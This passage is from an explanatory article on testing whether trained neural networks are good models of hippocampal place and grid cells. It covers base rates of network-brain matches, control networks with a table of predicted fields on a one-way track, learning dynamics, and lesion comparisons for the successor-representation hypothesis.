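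A match between a network and a brain can be evidence about the brain, but its strength depends on how often the match would occur anyway. Suppose 60% of networks trained to path-integrate developed grids, and 5% of networks trained on other tasks did. If networks were fair stand-ins for brains, finding grids in a brain would multiply the odds in favour of path integration by 12. If both percentages were 5%, finding grids would leave the odds unchanged. We can't estimate either percentage from one successful network, which is why the thousands of unsuccessful ones matter.

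Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, treat networks as a way to state many different hypotheses. A network's failure therefore counts against a particular combination of task, targets and design, not the whole approach.

### Comparisons that could count against a predictive map

Researchers could start with control networks, training one architecture on the same recorded paths with several different goals. For the one-way track from A to E with γ = 0.5, the table shows how active the unit for C would be at each place if its activity directly represented the answer the network was trained to give.

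| Training goal | At A | At B | At C | At D | At E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the present place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the present place and predict the next | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict all later places, as in an SR | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall earlier places | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A field skewed backwards would fit both an SR and a network that predicts only one step ahead, so only the activity at A distinguishes them. Bennett and colleagues made a similar comparison, testing successor features against place cells without prediction, and found a clearer advantage for prediction in the subiculum than in CA1.

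The controls should include networks that learn something other than an SR from the same movements, because these can also be sensitive to an animal's habits. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, trained a model to find slowly changing features in visual input, then made its activity sparse. The model developed place cells or head-direction cells depending only on how the simulated animal moved.

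Networks that end up alike can still differ in how they learn. Sun and colleagues found that only the clone model reliably split the two tracks in the same order as the mice. If an SR on the one-way track learns purely by one-step updating, the field of the cell for E should grow backwards by one place per run, reaching D, then C, then B. Eligibility traces could extend it over several places in one run. Fang and Stachenfeld compared fields before and after learning, but testing this prediction would need recordings from the first few laps.

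A model should also predict results that its designers do not yet know. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete treat the older, hand-built attractor models of grid cells as the standard. Those models implied that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across environments and states, including sleep, and later recordings confirmed this. Trained networks mostly reproduced a known pattern. The locked doors were a more demanding test of the predictive map, because an SR over places implied a change near the doors that CA1 did not show.

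Brain lesions are informative when researchers also damage the corresponding part of the model and compare the resulting mistakes. Fang and Stachenfeld's agent does not use its prediction network to choose, so removing that network after training would leave its choices unchanged. If an agent did use an SR to choose, removing it would leave the agent unable to adjust immediately when a reward moved.

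| Role of the hippocampus | Effect of silencing it only after learning | Effect if the reward then moves |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions train other regions | Familiar choices survive | The animal relearns at its usual pace |
| It stores an SR that guides choice | Familiar choices survive if the animal also has habits | The animal loses its quick adjustment |
| It represents only the present place | Choices that depend on location suffer | The animal has trouble at both old and new goals |

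Mishchanchuk and colleagues' lever experiment counts against the idea that the hippocampus only trains other regions, because damage to ventral CA1 impaired mice that had already mastered the task. But that task depended on inferring a hidden context. To test an SR, researchers would have to silence the hippocampus or the subiculum after an animal had learned a long route, and then move the reward in a revaluation test.
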